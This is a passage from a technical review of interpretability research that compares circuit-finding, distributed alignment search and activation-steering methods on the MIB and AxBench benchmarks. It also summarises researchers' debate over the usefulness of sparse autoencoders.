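| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 1.71 | 1.70 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 1.87 | 1.22 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Easy ARC, Gemma-2 | 1.70 | 1.63 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

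On CPR, the submissions beat the baselines in five of the nine comparisons, by up to 15 per cent. On CMD, they beat the baselines in three, by 0.01 each, tied in two and lost in four. The CMD baselines leave out exact activation patching, which had also scored 0.02 for IOI on GPT-2. CMD left little room for improvement on IOI and arithmetic, where the baselines already scored between 0.00 and 0.03. There was more room on the hard science questions, where the best baseline scored 0.18, but no team submitted a circuit for them. The missing submissions may reflect limited memory or computing time more than any weakness in the methods.

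The third team's method, which scores whole paths from input to output instead of single edges, did well for IOI on GPT-2. On Qwen-2.5, however, its CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues write that all the submissions were better than or comparable to even the strongest baselines, which overstates this method's results.

### Non-linear training for causal variables

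One team submitted two methods for locating variables, both extensions of distributed alignment search (DAS). The simpler extension passes the features that DAS learns through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The more flexible one uses a small neural network:

h = GeLU(Ux)

x̂ = tanh(Vh)

Here x holds the features, training sets the weights U and V, and GeLU is a smoother relative of ReLU.

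On Llama-3.1, the tanh version raised the average accuracy over layers for three variables that had been hard to isolate, from 75 to 84 per cent for a city's continent, from 58 to 70 for its country and from 63 to 72 for its language. The more flexible version did about as well on these variables, and raised the score for answer order in the multiple-choice questions from 77 to 81. For the carry in addition, the tanh version scored 53 against 54 for plain DAS. The team didn't submit the more flexible version for that task, so the results don't settle whether Llama-3.1 stores the carry in some non-linear form.

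A very flexible featurizer can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues warn. This is less of a worry here because the neural network operates only during training, so the gain may come from a better search for an ordinary subspace. The neural network also didn't clearly beat the tanh version, as it should have if flexibility alone produced the high scores. Training both on a language model with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did with SAEs, would still be useful.

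### Steering methods after ReFT-r1

The table shows how the best-known steering methods have scored on AxBench since its release. Scores are out of 2, for the layer 20 concepts of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The last two columns are for concepts that were not in a method's training data, which only some methods can handle.

| Method | Date | 2B | 9B | 2B, unseen | 9B, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
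| Prompting | January 2025 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | January 2025 | 0.509 | 0.630 | | |
| RePS, single vector | May 2025 | 0.606 | 0.892 | | |
| HyperSteer | June 2025 | 0.742 | 1.091 | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| PSR, all layers | May 2026 | 0.871 | 1.120 | | |
| FLAS | May 2026 | 1.025 | 1.185 | 1.015 | 1.113 |

Reference-free preference steering (RePS), from Wu, Yu and colleagues, trains on pairs of responses to the same request, one with the concept and one without. It compares how likely the steered model is to write each:

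Δ = β × (average log-probability per token with the concept) − (average log-probability per token without it)

loss = −log σ(Δ) + a matching term for removing the concept

The weight β is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model assigns a low probability to the concept response. With β = 1 and averages of −1.2 and −1.0, Δ is −0.2 and the first term of the loss is 0.80. If training changes the averages to −1.0 and −2.0, Δ rises to 1 and the term falls to 0.31. To compute the removal term, the method deletes the vector's direction from the activations and rewards the plain response instead of the concept response.

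Better tuning with the older objective accounts for about 60 per cent of the improvement over ReFT-r1 on both models. The vector that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained this way scored 0.568 and 0.788. They also used RePS to train two larger kinds of edit, LoRA and LoReFT, which beat prompting on the 2B model, scoring 0.793 and 0.805, but fell well short of it on the 9B model.

In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) train a second language model to write the steering vector. This model takes as input the concept description and the steered model's activations on the user's request, so the vector can differ from one request to the next. On the 2B model, the full version scored 0.742, while a version given only the concept description scored 0.512, about the same as ReFT-r1. HyperSteer led prompting by at most 0.016 on familiar concepts, which is effectively a tie, and scored clearly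 lower than prompting on unseen ones.

Heyman and Vandeputte based their prompt steering replacement (PSR) on the finding that a prompt changes some tokens much more than others. At each token, PSR adds

α × ReLU(h · w + b) × z

where h is the activation vector, z the steering direction and α the overall strength. Training sets w and b, which decide how much steering each token gets. If h · w + b is 2, the token gets 2αz, and if it is −1, the token gets nothing. The best version does this in every layer and trains on the difference between its own activations and those that a steering prompt produces.

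Varying the strength accounted for a small part of the gain. A constant vector in every layer, trained in the same way, scored 0.783 and 1.053, against 0.871 and 1.120 for PSR. On the 2B model, PSR's answers were also noticeably less relevant than prompted ones. PSR did not consistently beat prompting in another test, which checks whether answers follow formatting instructions, but the two worked well together. On Gemma-2-9B, adding a single-layer version of PSR to the prompt raised accuracy in this test from 85.7 to 93.1 per cent with almost no loss of coherence.

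Flow-based activation steering (FLAS), which Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, introduced, moves each activation vector in several small steps. A network v reads the current vector, the concept description c and the time reached so far, and decides where to go next:

h(k+1) = h(k) + (T / N) × v(h(k), kT / N, c)

N is the number of steps, usually 3, and T controls the strength. With N = 3 and T = 2, each step moves by two thirds of v. The path can bend because v can change between steps. For example, if v is (3, 0), then (3, 1.5), then (0, 3), a path starting at (0, 0) goes to (2, 0), then (4, 1), then (4, 3). Using a single step lowered the 2B model's score on unseen concepts from 1.015 to 0.837.

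FLAS is the only method in the table that beat prompting on unseen concepts. It used one fixed steering strength, while AxBench had tuned the strength for each concept. But it needed somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting. Its network for the 2B model also has 98 million parameters, while a steering vector for that model has 2,304 numbers. People can compare a steering vector with others or look up which tokens it favours, but a network of this size is itself hard to interpret. The rise in steering scores is therefore better evidence of progress in controlling models than of progress in understanding them.

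### Has steering caught up with prompting?

By AxBench's own measure, newer methods have overtaken prompting, at least for the 2B and 9B models, but their lead is smaller on the larger model. FLAS beat prompting on unseen concepts by 0.253 on the 2B model but by only 0.022 on the 9B model, which is less than the margin of error that Jin and colleagues give for their 2B result. PSR's lead fell from 0.140 to 0.045. If this trend continued, prompting would be ahead again on larger models. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and their best vectors trailed prompting by more than 0.25 on both.

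The prompting baseline has also not been updated. The later papers tune their own methods but reuse AxBench's original prompting scores, which came from prompts written by GPT-4o-mini. Tuning can matter as much as a new method. LoRA's rise from 0.641 to 0.914 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* involved no new kind of steering. The paper tried four learning rates and chose each concept's rate using the other 499 concepts, although the test conditions also differed.

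A broader test, *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, is less favourable to the new methods. It covers 23 methods, including HyperSteer, PSR and FLAS, and stronger effects than prompting's always came with more side effects. The training examples came from a different language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the test measures knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks as well as AxBench's ratings. On the 9B model, PSR in all layers raised the concept rating by 1.30 points but lowered the other scores by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. The new methods' lead on AxBench therefore comes with side effects that AxBench mostly doesn't measure, though someone who needs a very strong effect might still choose them over prompting.

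### The lines of methods side by side

The table shows one or two examples from each line. Scores in different rows are on different scales.

| Test | Model | Older method | Old score | Newer method | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing with one latent, accuracy | Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka SAE, December 2024 | 0.774 | BeFOND, October 2026 | 0.789 |
| RAVEL Disentangle | Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK SAE, July 2024 | 0.748 | BeFOND, October 2026 | 0.827 |
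| IOI circuit, CPR | Llama-3.1-8B | EAP-IG, 2024 | 2.08 | Stable edges and optimised selection, 2025 | 2.39 |
| City's country, per cent | Llama-3.1-8B | DAS, as tested in MIB, 2025 | 58 | DAS with tanh, 2025 | 70 |
| Carry in addition, per cent | Llama-3.1-8B | DAS, as tested in MIB, 2025 | 54 | DAS with tanh, 2025 | 53 |
| AxBench steering | Gemma-2-2B | ReFT-r1, January 2025 | 0.509 | FLAS, May 2026 | 1.025 |
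| AxBench steering | Gemma-2-9B | ReFT-r1, January 2025 | 0.630 | FLAS, May 2026 | 1.185 |

Every model in the table came out in 2024 and has at most 9 billion parameters. Keeping the model fixed makes the scores comparable, but it means the methods may be improving on models that few people still use. A few tests used newer models. Jin and colleagues got 0.960 on unseen concepts with Qwen3-4B, and Wu, Yu and colleagues used Gemma 3. SAEs can also be tested on larger models. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2, which has SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

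Researchers can also tune a method to a benchmark, on purpose or not. MIB's private test sets make this harder. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the training responses and judges the results. HyperSteer and FLAS were trained on up to 16,000 concepts in this format, so they may have learned to write what GPT-4o-mini counts as an example of a concept. Testing on unseen concepts doesn't rule this out, because those concepts come from the same SAE labels and the results go to the same judge. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* adds that AxBench draws its test requests at random instead of designing them to test particular concepts. A method could therefore improve on AxBench without getting much better at the steering tasks people care about.

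### What researchers concluded

Mueller and colleagues saw MIB's results as a sign of real progress because the better circuit methods beat random circuits and some older methods by wide margins. Others drew more pessimistic conclusions from the SAE results, and some changed what they worked on.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give basic SAE research a lower priority, at least for the time being, partly because its SAEs had failed to beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Other groups had reported similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and SAEs had known flaws such as feature absorption. The team also thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they beat baselines should be easier to find. The successes it knew of, such as the one with regular expressions, seemed niche or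 contrived. It planned to study differences between models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

The argument from the lack of successes holds only if researchers had tried the right tasks. Marks thought they had often picked applications where interpretability had little chance of offering anything special. The DeepMind team agreed that it could have chosen better tasks.

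The team still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, and it praised Matryoshka SAEs for reducing absorption with a fairly small change to the training loss. It wanted future work to focus more on the causes of such flaws and less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. That preference fits the weak link between reconstruction and probing scores. Later in 2025, Callum McDougall, who co-wrote the announcement, and others released Gemma Scope 2, whose SAEs use the Matryoshka loss. The release makes SAEs easier for others to use, but it doesn't show that the team had changed its mind about their promise.

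Marks drew two lessons from the strong baselines. When a simple method matches an SAE on a task, the SAE's success there is weaker evidence for SAEs than it had seemed, and tasks where interpretability has an advantage are rarer than people had thought. The weight of each lesson depends on the baseline. If researchers examine a linear probe to find an accidental clue in a dataset, they are still doing interpretability, so the credit mostly moves from SAEs to probes. If they only use the probe as a classifier, Marks counts it as ordinary machine learning, and its success makes interpretability in general look less useful. He therefore thought some people were blaming SAEs for results that should have made them doubt the whole field.

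How much people needed to change their minds also depended on what they had hoped for. Some had wanted a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, so they could check it for dangers. Marks agreed that SAEs had fallen well short of that. He had never relied on that hope himself, because he thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough and partial versions should already be useful.

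Anthropic's researchers kept working on methods related to SAEs, and published their study of how a model plans rhymes in the same month as DeepMind's announcement. One participant in the discussion of the announcement liked this work because the researchers accept that people may have to correct the units by hand, and so give up the idea that the units are the model's "true" concepts. On this view, SAEs are closer to a clustering method, useful for suggesting hypotheses for other methods to test. The same participant wasn't sure that SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need no access to a model's internals.

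Defenders of SAEs mostly argue that the tests used them badly. Arad and colleagues blame the choice of latents for the low steering scores, as do Jørgensen and Hansen. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead blame the directions that SAEs learn, and think better training could fix them. BeFOND's gain on RAVEL is some of the best evidence so far that training was part of the problem. Another critic of DeepMind's decision cared little about SAEs themselves but defended the broader aim of training one model to interpret another without labels, arguing that only unsupervised learning can reveal something new.
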